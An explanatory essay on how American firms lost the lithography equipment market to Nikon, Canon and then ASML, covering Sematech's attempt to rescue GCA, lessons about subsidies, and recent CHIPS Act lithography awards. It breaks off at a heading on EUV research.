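# How the United States lost the lithography industry, and how that history is used in the debate over AI chip export controls

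## How American firms built the lithography market and lost it, 1973 to 1988

Lithography is the step in chipmaking in which a machine projects a circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on a silicon wafer. American firms made nearly all of these machines in the late 1970s. Nikon and Canon of Japan took most of the market in the 1980s, and the Dutch firm ASML is now the only maker of the most advanced machines. People often cite this history as a precedent when they argue over American export controls on AI chips, which require government permission to sell such chips abroad.

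A lithography machine shines light through a mask, a glass plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, onto a coating called photoresist. The light changes the resist wherever it lands. A solvent then washes away part of the resist, and acid or gas eats into the material that is no longer covered. Because a chip is a stack of layers, the chipmaker repeats this cycle many times. The later steps can only follow the outline left by the light, so the sharpness of the projected image limits how small a feature can be.

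### What sets the smallest feature

Engineers estimate that limit with a short formula:

smallest feature = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

Wavelength is the colour of the light, and shorter wavelengths print finer lines. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers; the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Advancing miniaturization requires the use of steppers in lithography* (2019) describes it as the size of the lens opening. The factor k1 is a number that accounts for everything else that affects how fine the lines can be, such as resist quality and how the light strikes the mask. It cannot fall below 0.25 for a single exposure of evenly spaced lines.

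The k1 of early machines can be calculated from their published specifications. Nikon's 1981 model used 436-nanometre light and an aperture of 0.3 to print lines of 1.2 microns (thousandths of a millimetre), according to the museum's *g-line stepper (reduction-projection exposure system)*. Those figures give a k1 of about 0.8, and the specifications of Canon's 1986 machine and Nikon's 1987 machine give similar values. The table therefore uses 0.8 for the first stepper sold by the American company GCA. It also calculates the resolution of two modern machines: immersion DUV, which uses deep ultraviolet light and a film of water between lens and wafer, and EUV, which uses extreme ultraviolet light. Their wavelengths come from ZEISS's *The semiconductor industry supports the production of microchips*, their apertures are the commonly quoted ones, and their k1 values are those that roughly reproduce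 the resolution ASML advertises.

| Machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | k1 | Smallest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCA DSW 4800 (late 1970s) | 436 nm | 0.28 | 0.8 | about 1,250 nm |
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 0.27 | about 39 nm |
| EUV (first production generation) | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 0.32 | about 13 nm |

Features shrank about 32-fold between the first row and the second. Shorter wavelengths account for a factor of only 2.3, better lenses for nearly 5, and gains in k1 for another 3. For most of this history, then, a firm that could design and polish better lenses had an advantage that rivals could not offset with a brighter or shorter-wavelength lamp.

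### From contact printing to the Micralign

Until the early 1970s, chipmakers clamped the mask directly against the wafer, because any gap blurred the image. Dirt caught between the mask and the wafer ruined chips and damaged the mask, which then printed its flaws on every later wafer. The engineer Jere Buckley recalls in Invention & Technology's *The Near Impossibility Of Making A Microchip* that Texas Instruments bought masks by the truckload, used each one six to ten times and sent it to landfill.

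The US Air Force wanted more complex chips than this method could deliver. In June 1967 it gave Perkin-Elmer, an optics company in Connecticut, a contract for a machine that would project the mask's image from a distance. The first attempt needed 16 lens elements. Glass bends each wavelength differently, so the design worked only in a narrow band of the ultraviolet and wasted most of the lamp's light. Perkin-Elmer's optical designer Abe Offner then replaced the lenses with two curved mirrors, which focus all wavelengths alike. The mirrors formed an accurate image only within a thin ring, so he used only that ring. As the mask and wafer moved together, a curved strip of light a millimetre wide scanned the mask, exposing a whole wafer in 10 to 12 seconds.

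Perkin-Elmer launched the machine, the Micralign, in 1973 and sold the first one to Texas Instruments the following year for $98,000. Chipmakers had been building their own contact printers for about $10,000. Perkin-Elmer's early marketing stressed the saving on masks, which now lasted at least 100,000 exposures, but the larger gain was in the share of chips that worked, which rose from 30 to 65 per cent for the logic chip of a pocket calculator. Improvements at each masking step multiply, so if a chip needs eight steps, raising the success rate of each from 86 to 95 per cent is enough to double the output of good chips. A manager at Texas Instruments reckoned that the machines paid for themselves in ten months. By the mid-1970s Perkin-Elmer was the industry's largest equipment supplier, according to Chip History's *Perkin Elmer*. In the early 1980s chipmakers were running more than 2,000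 Micraligns.

The firms this success ruined were also American. Cobilt, a California company, had sold hundreds of contact aligners around the world. According to former employees in interviews published by SemiWiki, it tried and failed to build its own projection machine, and Applied Materials acquired it in 1981.

### The stepper

A projection aligner printed the whole wafer at full size in one scan, so the mask had to be as fine as the chip, and one image had to fit a wafer that heat had slightly warped. The David W. Mann division of GCA, a Massachusetts company, built mask-making machines called photo-repeaters, which shrink the pattern of one chip and print it repeatedly across a glass plate. According to Chip History's *GCA*, Bill Tobey of GCA saw that such a machine could print directly on the wafer, and Griffith Resor led the team that built it. The machine was called the DSW 4800,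 for "direct step on wafer". *Global Competitiveness of U.S. Advanced-Technology Manufacturing Industries* (Fletcher, Puffert and colleagues, 1991), a study for the US International Trade Commission, dates it to 1976, but the Japanese museum dates it to 1978.

The stepper's lens shrank the mask pattern tenfold and exposed one small square of the wafer at a time, and the stage moved the wafer between exposures. A lens that covers a small field can have a wider aperture, and a tenfold reduction shrinks the mask's own errors by the same factor. The DSW 4800 resolved features of about one micron, while Perkin-Elmer had designed the Micralign for two. Chip History gives more weight to overlay, the accuracy with which each new layer lands on the one beneath. A stepper can realign and refocus as it crosses the wafer, so warping affects it less.

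Chipmakers still had reasons not to buy the stepper. The analyst G. Dan Hutcheson, in Chip History's *Lithography tool and competitive transition history*, writes that a stepper cost $600,000 and processed 11 wafers an hour, while a projection aligner cost $240,000 and processed 40. The stepper therefore cost nine times as much per wafer of hourly capacity. A speck of dirt on its mask also appeared in every square, a problem that stopped a new stepper-only production line at the memory-chip maker Mostek. Once chipmakers learned to keep the optics clean, wafers from steppers averaged one defect per square inch, compared with four from projection aligners. A good 64-kilobit memory chip then cost about a fifth as much to make with a stepper as with an aligner. Hutcheson is not a neutral source, because he made his name by forecasting this outcome, but chipmakers did switch to steppers as he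 describes.

According to Hutcheson, the market leader at the time, evidently Perkin-Elmer, was reluctant to ship projection aligners to Japanese chipmakers, so Japan had to move to steppers first.

### The loss in numbers

World sales of wafer-exposure machines nearly tripled between 1982 and 1989. American sales slipped from $240 million to $215 million in the same years, while Japanese sales grew almost sixfold. Fletcher and colleagues rank the suppliers as follows:

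| | 1982 (world sales $415 million) | 1989 (world sales $1,207 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perkin-Elmer (US), 32.6% | Nikon (Japan), 37.9% |
| 2 | Canon (Japan), 15.8% | Canon (Japan), 24.1% |
| 3 | Nikon (Japan), 13.5% | General Signal (US), owner of GCA, 9.3% |
| 4 | GCA (US), 10.4% | ASM Lithography (Netherlands), 8.8% |
| 5 | Eaton (US), 5.6% | Silicon Valley Group (US), heir to Perkin-Elmer's business, 5.8% |
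| All US firms | 58.3% | 17.6% |
| All Japanese firms | 34.5% | 70.7% |

Pieczulewski's 1995 MIT master's thesis, *Benchmarking Semiconductor Lithography Equipment Development & Sourcing Practices Among Leading-Edge U.S. Manufacturers*, cites the commission's study but gives slightly different figures, with the American share falling from 62 to 21 per cent and the Japanese share rising from 38 to 70. The commission's own figures are preferable, though both sets show the same shift from American to Japanese firms.

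Pieczulewski also puts the American share at "nearly 90%" in the late 1970s. That is compatible with the 58 per cent for 1982, because Canon entered the wafer-exposure business in 1979, Nikon began selling steppers in 1980 or 1981, and both were already large by 1982. If the 90 per cent is right, more than two-fifths of the American decline had happened by 1982, while GCA still led in steppers. Part of the decline was in cheaper machines. Canon's first success was an automated proximity aligner, which holds the mask just above the wafer. Perkin-Elmer had made that technology look obsolete, but Canon's version was good enough that many chipmakers chose it over more expensive machines.

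Perkin-Elmer accounted for two-thirds of the American loss of market share in the rankings between 1982 and 1989, though GCA usually gets more attention. Perkin-Elmer's share fell by about 27 points because customers stopped buying projection aligners. The company spent well over $100 million in the mid-1980s on a machine that would combine stepping with scanning, but could not make it work in time. GCA was the American firm best placed to pick up those customers. It held 48 per cent of the stepper market as late as 1984, but in 1988 Nikon held 49 per cent.

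### Why Nikon beat GCA

The best-known account is Chris Miller's *Chip War* (2022), a popular history of the semiconductor industry. In the passages quoted by steve.blog (2024), Nikon first supplied lenses for GCA's stepper as a partner, then acquired one of GCA's machines, reverse engineered it and soon outsold GCA. Miller also blames GCA's mismanagement, internal chaos and arrogance toward customers, according to *Part 3 Summary*, from SuperSummary's study guide to the book. Flamm (2024), an economist who studies the industry, calls the book less successful as economic history and says it has significant omissions, but his review, also titled *Chip War*, does not discuss GCA.

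The older records support Miller's account of GCA's failings. Fletcher and colleagues print a 1988 memorandum from the firm ACT International, according to which Japanese users by 1980 found the DSW 4800 unreliable, slow, hard to operate and often out of service. Those users had begun to set their own performance standards instead of accepting American ones. GCA knew this but held that a machine good enough for American chipmakers should be good enough for Japanese ones. American and European chip companies made similar complaints, and officials at the European companies said that the machine's ultraviolet light degraded its own lenses.

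GCA could not easily fix that last fault because it bought its lenses from an outside supplier, usually said to be the German firm Zeiss. Nikon, which had made microscope lenses since 1925, ground its own. It had also built precise controls for observatory telescopes, and a stepper requires both skills.

The evidence for copying is weaker. Nikon did study a GCA machine, which apparently came from Toshiba, one of Japan's large chipmakers. Nikon's American subsidiary told the commission that the company had developed its stepper independently. Fletcher and colleagues note that people in the American industry widely blamed reverse engineering, but conclude that much of the shift had other causes. Copying could have brought Nikon level with GCA, but it does not explain how Nikon got ahead. In 1981 Nikon introduced a lens that reduced the pattern fivefold instead of tenfold. Each exposure now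 covered more than twice the area, and the machine processed wafers nearly three times as fast as its predecessor, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. GCA followed with its own fivefold stepper in 1983.

Many Americans at the time blamed the Japanese government instead. In 1976 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), under pressure from politicians who feared IBM, brought Hitachi, Fujitsu, Toshiba, Mitsubishi and NEC into the VLSI Project, a four-year research association for very-large-scale integrated circuits. The project spent about $72 million a year, roughly half of it public money, which was less than the $96 million Texas Instruments alone spent on research in 1977. Three of the project's six research groups worked on lithography.

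Pieczulewski argues that the project was not a campaign to capture the lithography market. Nikon and Canon were not members but outside contractors, who sold prototypes to the project and had no share in its research results. The project paid Canon between a fifth and a quarter of what its machine cost to develop. The two firms benefited most from receiving a demanding specification from five very large customers, because they learned what to build and that someone would buy it. Canon had to commit 30 engineers, and Pieczulewski doubts that it could have agreed on a direction without such a target.

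One weakness in this argument is that Canon's machine was a projection aligner, the older technology, and Pieczulewski gives no comparable figure for Nikon's stepper. He does report that MITI encouraged Nikon to enter the business, and the ACT memorandum goes further, saying that the project in effect funded the stepper's development through a purchase order for a machine due at Toshiba by the end of March 1981. So the state did help, perhaps a good deal in Nikon's case.

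Still, several details count against a master plan. Two of the project's three lithography groups pursued electron beams and X-rays, neither of which replaced light in mass production. Hutcheson relates in Chip History that Nikon's fivefold stepper was a rogue effort by a small team under Shoichiro Yoshida, while the company's official programme stayed with tenfold reduction. The project itself ended in 1980, when GCA still had several years to respond.

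Japanese chipmakers kept helping Nikon after the project's money ran out. The fullest description comes from the president of SVG Lithography, the company that took over Perkin-Elmer's business, who testified before the trade commission in January 1991. The witness called Nikon's first prototype "a very lousy machine" and said Japanese chipmakers installed it in a factory next to GCA's stepper, compared the two for three or four years and told Nikon what to change, until Nikon's was better. Nikon then redesigned it to cut the cost, because at first it could not match GCA's prices in the United States. The witness was a competitor of Nikon's with an interest in showing how much help it had received, but the ACT memorandum independently describes Toshiba and Nikon working closely on the first system, and quotes a user who called it the "best built, best adjusted GCA stepper". Nikon took 20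 per cent of the Japanese stepper market in its first year and 60 per cent by 1984, when GCA had 30. The passages of *Chip War* that steve.blog quotes go straight from the copied machine to the lost market, leaving out the years of factory trials described in the commission's record.

Japanese firms also had broader advantages. In 1980 capital cost them 3.5 per cent after tax, compared with 13 per cent for American firms, and chip production was moving to Asia, along with the demand for equipment. But American makers of other chipmaking equipment faced the same conditions and lost much less market share. Between 1982 and 1989 their share fell from 72 to 62 per cent in ion implantation, which fires atoms into the silicon to change its electrical properties, and from 70 to 55 per cent in etching and cleaning. In lithography the American share fell by 41 points. Cheap capital and a growing home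 market helped Nikon, but most of that difference must come from something particular to lithography. The commission's staff attributed it largely to how well the machines performed.

Rebecca Henderson of MIT, who studied the lithography industry, argues in *The Fragmentation of Knowledge and the Failure of Established Firms* (1991) that leading firms fail to recognise architectural innovation, a change in how the parts of a product fit together. The industry's history fits this argument well. In about 15 years, Cobilt lost to Perkin-Elmer, Perkin-Elmer's projection aligner lost to the stepper, and GCA lost to Nikon. Leaders in this business regularly lost their position, and in the 1980s the firm ready to take over happened to be Japanese and had customers willing to spend years improving its product.

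American chipmakers did not want to depend on Japanese steppers. Intel paid for a stepper from Censor, a company in Liechtenstein, as an alternative, but the machine was expensive and came too slowly. Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore says in the SemiWiki interviews that the company ended up buying Japanese steppers "because it was the best available". Meanwhile, GCA's losses had forced it to sell off operations for whatever buyers would offer, and in 1988 General Signal bought the company.

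## The attempt to rescue American lithography, 1987 to 1993, and the lesson about subsidies

When General Signal bought GCA in 1988, the federal government had already begun funding a rescue of the American chip industry. Japan had passed the United States as the world's largest chip producer in 1985. The armed forces bought only a small part of American chip output, but their weapons depended on advanced chips. According to *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, policymakers feared that a weaker chip industry would leave American forces less able to face the larger armies of the Warsaw Pact. In February 1987, a Defense Department task force reported on American dependence on foreign chips. That August, 14 companies, including IBM, Intel, Motorola and Texas Instruments, formed the research consortium Sematech, and in December Congress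 authorised the Defense Department to help fund it.

Congress expected to give Sematech $100 million a year for five years. The members, which together owned about 80 per cent of American chipmaking capacity, matched the money with dues of $1 million to $15 million each. They also ran the programme. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, attended board meetings, but Congress limited the Defense Department's power to change the research. Sematech was modelled on Japan's VLSI Project. Robert Noyce, a co-founder of Intel, became its head.

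### From a model factory to the toolmakers

The founders planned to spend more than 80 per cent of the budget inside Sematech, mostly on a factory in Texas where members would develop better manufacturing methods together. DARPA doubted the plan and made Sematech promise to spend at least 20 per cent outside. In early 1989 Sematech surveyed its members, who expected to buy less than 40 per cent of the equipment for their most advanced factories from American suppliers and more than 60 per cent from Japanese ones. European chipmakers expected to buy only 30 per cent from American suppliers. Sematech concluded that the American toolmakers would not survive such losses and moved money from its own factory to them. By 1991 about 48 per cent of the budget went to outside research, and the factory was running at about 60 per cent of capacity.

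Critics told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that the change of direction was evidence of failure. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, was milder. Its *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992) said that a careful assessment of the suppliers in 1987 would have led to earlier funding for the critical projects and might have led to a cheaper factory. The delay was harmful in lithography, where Nikon had already overtaken GCA.

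### What Sematech spent on lithography

People usually quote $75 million as the cost of trying to save GCA. The fullest account of Sematech's spending, in the GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992), gives a larger figure for lithography because it covers more than one company. In the table, the smaller figures are part of the larger ones. The last row comes from CSIS and the rest from the GAO, whose totals include the amount budgeted for 1992.

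| Sematech spending, 1988 to 1992 | $ million | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 990 | 100% |
| Outside research, with equipment bought for projects | 371 | 37% |
| Lithography | 145 | 15% |
| Lithography, outside research only | 108 | 11% |
| GCA alone | 75 | 8% |

The $145 million went mainly to two suppliers, GCA and Silicon Valley Group (SVG), which had taken over Perkin-Elmer's lithography business. If the $75 million figure for GCA is right, the company received about half of the total. The $37 million difference between the two lithography figures is probably equipment, including steppers that Sematech bought from GCA for testing. Since taxpayers supplied half of Sematech's income, the federal contribution to GCA was roughly $37 million over five years.

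In *Rewire*, a report on chip subsidies for the Center for a New American Security, Miller (2022) writes that lithography took around half of Sematech's budget in the late 1980s. The GAO's figures do not support this. Members and governments had paid in about $370 million by the end of 1989, so even if Sematech had spent its entire five-year lithography budget by then, the share would have been under two-fifths. Miller may have been thinking of the outside contracts alone, where lithography took nearly 40 per cent. The difference matters because a reader of *Rewire* could conclude that the government made an enormous bet on lithography and lost. Lithography was Sematech's largest research project, but most of the consortium's money went elsewhere.

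### GCA's last five years

Tech Monitor reported at the time that General Signal paid $49.6 million for GCA's shares and took on its debt, which brought the price to between $70 million and $80 million. General Signal was a Connecticut conglomerate that already owned a smaller stepper business, Ultratech.

Sematech started by buying 14 upgraded versions of GCA's existing stepper, the AutoStep 200, and putting them on the production lines of IBM, Motorola, National Semiconductor and Advanced Micro Devices. The chipmakers recorded how the machines performed and how well GCA supported them, and GCA was to use the results in designing its next stepper, the XLS. Japanese chipmakers had done much the same for Nikon ten years earlier. The trials went reasonably well. IBM bought all four of its machines afterwards, while Advanced Micro Devices leased two and sent two back.

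The XLS was harder. In the spring of 1991 it was behind schedule and still had trouble with its lens, according to GAO's *SEMATECH's Efforts to Develop and Transfer Manufacturing Technology* (1991). GAO interviewed executives from seven member companies, and none was sure that GCA or SVG would sell enough machines to compete. Three feared that GCA would miss the "window of opportunity" for the coming generation of chips. Three others thought Sematech had taken GCA from no chance to some chance. One said Nikon had needed ten years to take a significant share of the market from GCA, so nobody should expect GCA to win it back in two or three.

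In July 1992 the GAO reported that GCA and SVG had introduced machines that "close this technology gap" with Japan. Digital Equipment had chosen XLS steppers for a new factory making chips with half-micron lines, and thought GCA might be gaining customers in Korea. At least two other Sematech members had bought a deep-ultraviolet version to develop processes for finer lines. The National Security Agency and a Navy research centre also had machines.

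General Signal nevertheless decided within months to sell its chip-equipment division, which had lost about $7 million on sales of $135 million in the first nine months of 1992. The company wanted to put its capital and its managers' time into other businesses. It expected the exit to cost $58.2 million after tax, covering the loss on the sale, future operating losses, severance and idle plants. Tech Monitor doubted that many buyers would come forward, and nobody bought GCA. General Signal closed it in May 1993, according to *FAB / VOL. II*, an online history of the stepper business. That year Ultratech's managers bought the company from General Signal and then took it public, according to SEMI's *Oral History Interview Arthur Zafiropoulo*.

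### Perkin-Elmer's business finds a buyer

Perkin-Elmer had also wanted to leave lithography. IBM helped keep the business open because it had worked with Perkin-Elmer on the Micrascan, an early scanner. A scanner sweeps light across each area of the wafer as the mask and wafer move together. SVG, a California toolmaker that had earlier tried to buy GCA, acquired Perkin-Elmer's lithography business in 1990.

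SVG's chief executive, Papken Der Torossian, recalled in an interview published by SemiWiki that when SVG bought the Micrascan, it ran for less than an hour on average before failing, and that IBM could not use it. SVG needed two and a half years and tens of millions of dollars to fix it. The sale had also delayed Sematech's contract, so the public money arrived late. SVG unveiled the improved Micrascan II in June 1992, for chips with 0.35-micron lines, and stayed in lithography until ASML bought the company.

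In 1991 an executive suggested to the GAO that SVG might give the United States a leader even if GCA failed, because SVG's machine worked on a different principle from everyone else's. SVG never became the leader, but it outlived GCA. It had an unusual machine and a large customer that wanted it to exist, while GCA sold a conventional stepper in direct competition with Nikon and Canon and had an owner that was losing interest. Two companies are too few to show which of these differences mattered most.

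### Why a competitive stepper did not sell

The XLS may have been less competitive than the GAO thought. The auditors did not test it. They relied on written answers from Sematech, its members and DARPA, and said they had no time to ask chipmakers outside the consortium. Everyone who answered had helped to pay for the machine. Still, Digital Equipment was willing to build a factory around it, which is better evidence than a favourable answer to an auditor.

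Chipmakers would have had little reason to switch suppliers, even for a very good stepper. By 1991 Japanese firms had more than 80 per cent of the world market. Chipmakers do not usually change steppers in a running factory, and the GAO noted that Sematech members might have to wait until they built a new factory to use better equipment. Intel estimated that a factory for the 16-megabit memory chip, the half-micron generation due in 1993 and 1994, would cost $720 million, twice as much as one for the previous generation. A company spending that much needs a supplier that will still be there to service the machines, so General Signal's announcement must have frightened off some of GCA's remaining buyers.

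GCA's smaller scale was also a disadvantage. The trade commission's market shares for 1989 imply lithography sales of about $457 million for Nikon and $112 million for General Signal. General Signal therefore had about a quarter of Nikon's revenue from which to recover the cost of designing each new lens and stage. Sematech's $75 million reduced that cost for a few years, but it equaled only about two months of Nikon's sales.

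The consortium's members could have changed this. American chipmakers had 36.5 per cent of world chip sales in 1991. If they bought machines in proportion to those sales, Sematech's members could have given American lithography firms nearly 30 per cent of world orders, about three times General Signal's share in 1989. But the members had promised only to share the cost of research. Sematech's early contracts gave them the exclusive right to buy an improved machine for its first year, but did not require them to buy it. That rule kept a toolmaker from selling to other customers when it most needed sales, and Sematech dropped it in 1991.

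There was a good reason not to require Sematech's members to buy American machines. Chipmakers had formed Sematech because they were losing to Japanese competitors. Unless GCA's machines were as good as Japanese ones, a purchase requirement would have hurt the industry the programme was meant to save.

### Did Sematech fail?

Noyce said Sematech might be judged largely by its success in "saving America's optical stepper makers", and critics have used that test ever since. By that test, Miller concludes that Sematech failed. This is hard to dispute for lithography, although the failure was commercial. Sematech did help GCA and SVG build much better machines.

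The rest of the record is more favourable. American toolmakers lost market share at 4.5 per cent a year between 1981 and 1986, but only 0.5 per cent in 1991. American factories raised the share of chips on a wafer that passed their electrical test from 60 per cent in 1987 to 84 per cent in 1991, and narrowed the gap with Japan from 19 points to 9. Motorola first expected to buy most of the equipment for a new factory abroad, but later planned for almost 80 per cent of it to be American. Intel moved $150 million of purchases to American suppliers.

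The GAO said it was "not clear" how much of this was Sematech's doing. The cost of capital and the rise of the yen also affected the industry. AT&T, a member, warned that American chipmakers usually held their competitive position in recessions and lost it in recoveries, so one good year proved little. Members disagreed about whether membership had been worth the dues. Six said they were at least breaking even, and two said they had done so for the first time in 1991. Harris and LSI Logic said they had received less than they expected. Both had joined for the original programme on manufacturing methods and cared less about new equipment, so they gained less after Sematech turned towards toolmakers.

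Economists have tried to measure Sematech's effect by comparing its members with other American chip companies. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) considered two possibilities. If Sematech committed its members to research that would benefit the whole industry but that none would have funded alone, their research spending should rise, and there would be a case for public money. If it only let them share work that each would otherwise have done separately, their spending should fall, and the savings would give them enough reason to fund the consortium themselves. The study used data from 1971 to 1993 and found a small fall, of marginal statistical significance, according to *SEMATECH Revisited*, a 2003 National Academies review. Irwin and Klenow took this as support for the sharing explanation.

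That is a serious objection to the subsidy, but the effect is weak, and it concerns chipmakers' research budgets. GCA and SVG were suppliers. By 1991 almost half of Sematech's budget paid for work outside the consortium, so a chipmaker could spend less on its own research while its dues paid for more at a toolmaker. The result does not show whether the money spent at toolmakers was well spent.

Opinions differ on how much Sematech helped even the toolmakers that prospered. Several Sematech members told the GAO that its work with Applied Materials on etching machines was among its important successes. But in Miller's *Rewire*, former Applied Materials executives say Sematech had hardly any effect on their business. Miller thinks Sematech's biggest success was the industry roadmap, a shared timetable that let makers of chips, tools and software prepare for each new generation together. CSIS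 also praises the roadmap, and credits Sematech with easing the long-standing friction between chipmakers and their suppliers.

### The lesson about subsidies

Miller concludes that governments are good at training workers and at funding research and prototypes but poor at choosing companies, and that policy should aim at broad, long-term trends instead of trying to rescue particular firms. As evidence, he compares two companies that Taiwan and Singapore each helped to found in 1987 to make chips designed by others. Taiwan's TSMC became one of the largest companies in the world, while Singapore's Chartered Semiconductor lost money for years and was sold in 2009. Miller admits that it is hard to say why their results differed.

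His best counterexample to GCA is the university research that DARPA began to fund in the late 1970s into how engineers could design chips with millions of components. The funding followed a report that recommended spending just $500,000 a year on four long-term problems of this kind. The research led to the chip-design software industry, which three American firms now dominate and which is one of the chokepoints that American export controls rely on. DARPA funded work on a problem that no company was ready to solve, while Sematech was paying to catch up with competitors who had already solved theirs. *Rewire* therefore does not oppose subsidies as such, and recommends giving priority to research around chokepoints the United States still holds.

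CSIS calls GCA perhaps Sematech's biggest failure but draws a different lesson from it. It argues that Sematech could not build a supply chain from American firms alone, and that Congress was right to allow work with European and Japanese partners under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that provided $52 billion for the chip industry.

Defenders of subsidies can reply that GCA was not a fair test. They can say that the money came after Nikon had won, that it was small beside Nikon's revenue, and that no one had to buy the machines. The first point is the best supported, since the GAO faulted Sematech for noticing the toolmakers' decline too late. The second is weaker, because more money might have kept GCA open through the half-micron generation but would not by itself have given chipmakers a reason to leave Nikon. The third seems to me the most important, given how much Nikon had gained from committed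 customers and SVG from IBM.

 

### Public money for lithography since the CHIPS Act

The CHIPS Act set aside $39 billion to encourage companies to build factories and about $11 billion for research. Dan Kim, former chief economist of the office that awarded the factory money, compares the $39 billion with the $150 billion the industry invests every year. In ChinaTalk's *The Future of Economic Security with Dan Kim and Chris Miller*, Kim recalls Taiwanese suppliers saying they would consider moving to the United States once there was a third big factory there to sell to. Until then, exporting from Taiwan made more sense. GCA had faced the same difficulty, because a supplier needs orders as well as grants.

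Little of the money has gone to lithography, and none of the awards described here pays for an American rival to ASML's complete machines. Corning won up to $32 million to expand production of the special glass used in DUV and EUV machines, according to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In July 2026, Multibeam (2026) announced a letter of intent for $140 million. Its machine draws patterns with electron beams, but the project is about packaging, which connects finished chips to one another.

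The most ambitious award went to xLight, a start-up chaired by Intel's former chief executive Pat Gelsinger. The company is building a free-electron laser, in which magnets shake a fast beam of electrons until it gives off light. It hopes to supply EUV machines with more light at lower cost. The Commerce Department signed a letter of intent in December 2025 and a final award of $150 million in June 2026, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight* (2026). Under the letter of intent, the department would receive $150 million of xLight's shares, whereas Sematech's federal money came as grants. Taxpayers could therefore profit if xLight succeeds.

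Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the deal as a recovery of lost ground, saying that America had "ceded the frontier of advanced lithography to others". The plan is narrower, since NIST says xLight will start using its prototype in Albany, New York, in 2028 and demonstrate it on current EUV machines, all of which come from ASML. The deal fits the advice in *Rewire* and from CSIS fairly well, because the government is paying for a prototype of a new technology that would work within an allied supply chain.

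It does not remove the problem of finding a buyer. *xLight EUV bet* (Dina, 2026) reported that xLight was trying to raise another $350 million in June 2026. *xLight bets on EUV light source, eyes ASML deal* (Liang, 2026) reported that in August the company was still seeking a deal with ASML, and that Gelsinger was trying to bring in TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips. Without ASML's cooperation, xLight could have a working light source but no machine to put it in.

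## How the monopoly formed at ASML with American research and parts, 1984 to 2018

While Nikon was overtaking GCA, engineers in the Netherlands were struggling to sell a stepper. The electronics company Philips had begun developing one in the 1970s, and its engineers estimated that finishing it would cost more than $280 million in today's money. To cut costs, Philips moved the project in 1984 into a joint venture with ASM International, a Dutch maker of chip equipment. The venture became ASML. According to Hacker's *How ASML took over the world*, ASML's first machine used oil pressure to move the wafer. The mechanism was smooth and precise, but it leaked, and the machine failed commercially.

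ASM International gave up its stake in 1988, and Philips considered closing ASML. A Philips board member, Gerd Lorenz, feared that Europe would come to depend on Asia for strategic technology and won ASML more time. ASML used that time to build the PAS 5500, released in 1991. Nikon's competing machine was more precise, but the PAS 5500 consisted of separate modules that engineers could replace quickly at the customer's factory, which was a key reason IBM ordered it.

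The order did not end ASML's losses. SVG's Papken Der Torossian recalls in interviews published by SemiWiki that Philips offered him ASML for $60 million in 1992. He did not have the money and proposed a joint venture paid for in shares, but Philips wanted cash. This is one man's recollection, though it fits the slump in ASML's business at the time. The price was less than the $75 million Sematech spent on GCA. A purchase by SVG would have given ASML an American owner, but its engineers and the Philips laboratories they relied on would still have been in the Netherlands.

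### How Nikon and Canon lost the lead

Philips listed ASML on the Amsterdam and Nasdaq exchanges in 1995, as the chip market was starting to boom. Chuma and Aoshima, in *Determinants of Microlithography Industry Leadership*, a study for Japan's Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry (RIETI), give the market shares that followed:

| | 1995 | 1998 | 2000 | First half of 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
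| ASML | 14% | 23% | 30% | 45% |
| Nikon | 45% | 44% | 36% | 31% |
| Canon | 29% | 23% | 21% | 20% |

ASML bought SVG in 2001. The two companies' combined share the year before was 37 per cent, so the purchase accounts for about half of ASML's gain after 2000.

Chuma and Aoshima interviewed engineers and managers at ASML, Nikon and Canon and doubted that either outsourcing or modular design explained ASML's success, though many people in the industry credited them. ASML did buy its lenses from Zeiss and its wafer and mask stages from Philips, while Nikon and Canon made their own, and all three bought their light sources from outside. But Zeiss by then supplied no other lithography company, and many of ASML's staff had come from Philips, so ASML and these two suppliers worked much like a single company.

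Modular design explains IBM's order in 1991 better than it explains ASML's gains later in the decade. It saved time compared with Nikon, which needed 40 to 60 days to tune a finished machine while ASML needed 20 to 30. But Canon needed only 28 or 29, and by 2001 Japanese chipmakers saw no difference in how quickly the three companies delivered.

Chuma and Aoshima put more weight on shared research. As chipmakers printed features smaller than the wavelength of the light, the result depended more and more on the resist, the mask and the chipmaker's own process. ASML could work on all of these at IMEC, a research institute in Belgium. In one IMEC project in 1999, resist makers and engineers from Intel, Texas Instruments and Micron worked with an ASML machine that used 193-nanometre light. Nikon and Canon had long relationships with individual chipmakers but no comparable meeting place. Nikon's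 advantage in lens quality had also nearly disappeared by the late 1990s, because new instruments let every maker trace a lens error to its cause.

The Japanese companies were also weaker in software, which has to suit each chipmaker's process for the machine to run fast. A Canon engineer said that until a few years earlier, toolmakers had known almost nothing about what happened inside Japanese clean rooms. The years of factory trials that made Nikon's first stepper successful didn't necessarily provide this knowledge, because a chipmaker can tell a supplier what is wrong with a machine without revealing how it makes its chips. By the late 1990s, toolmakers needed both kinds of information. Interviews cannot show how much each of these factors mattered, and Nikon's Japanese customers were also losing ground at the time.

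### Immersion

In the early 2000s the industry planned to move from 193-nanometre light to 157. Ordinary lens glass absorbs the shorter wavelength, so Nikon had to make lenses from calcium fluoride, a brittle crystal that is expensive to polish. Burn Lin of TSMC advised ASML to keep the 193-nanometre light and switch to immersion, which puts water between the lens and the wafer. Water shortens the light's wavelength to about 134 nanometres, so immersion machines could print finer lines than the planned 157-nanometre machines.

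In July 2000 ASML (2000) announced that nine chipmakers had joined its 157-nanometre programme, so Hacker gives it too much credit in writing that its partnerships helped it avoid this technology, which proved a dead end. ASML did change course sooner than Nikon. It introduced its first immersion machine in 2003, and Nikon dropped 157 nanometres in 2005. By then ASML had 53 per cent of the market, helped by a machine with two stages that measured one wafer while exposing another. By 2010 it had two-thirds of the market, and its machines sold for $55 million when comparable ones from Nikon cost $30 million. ASML was therefore dominant before it had an EUV machine that chipmakers could use in production.

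### EUV in the American laboratories

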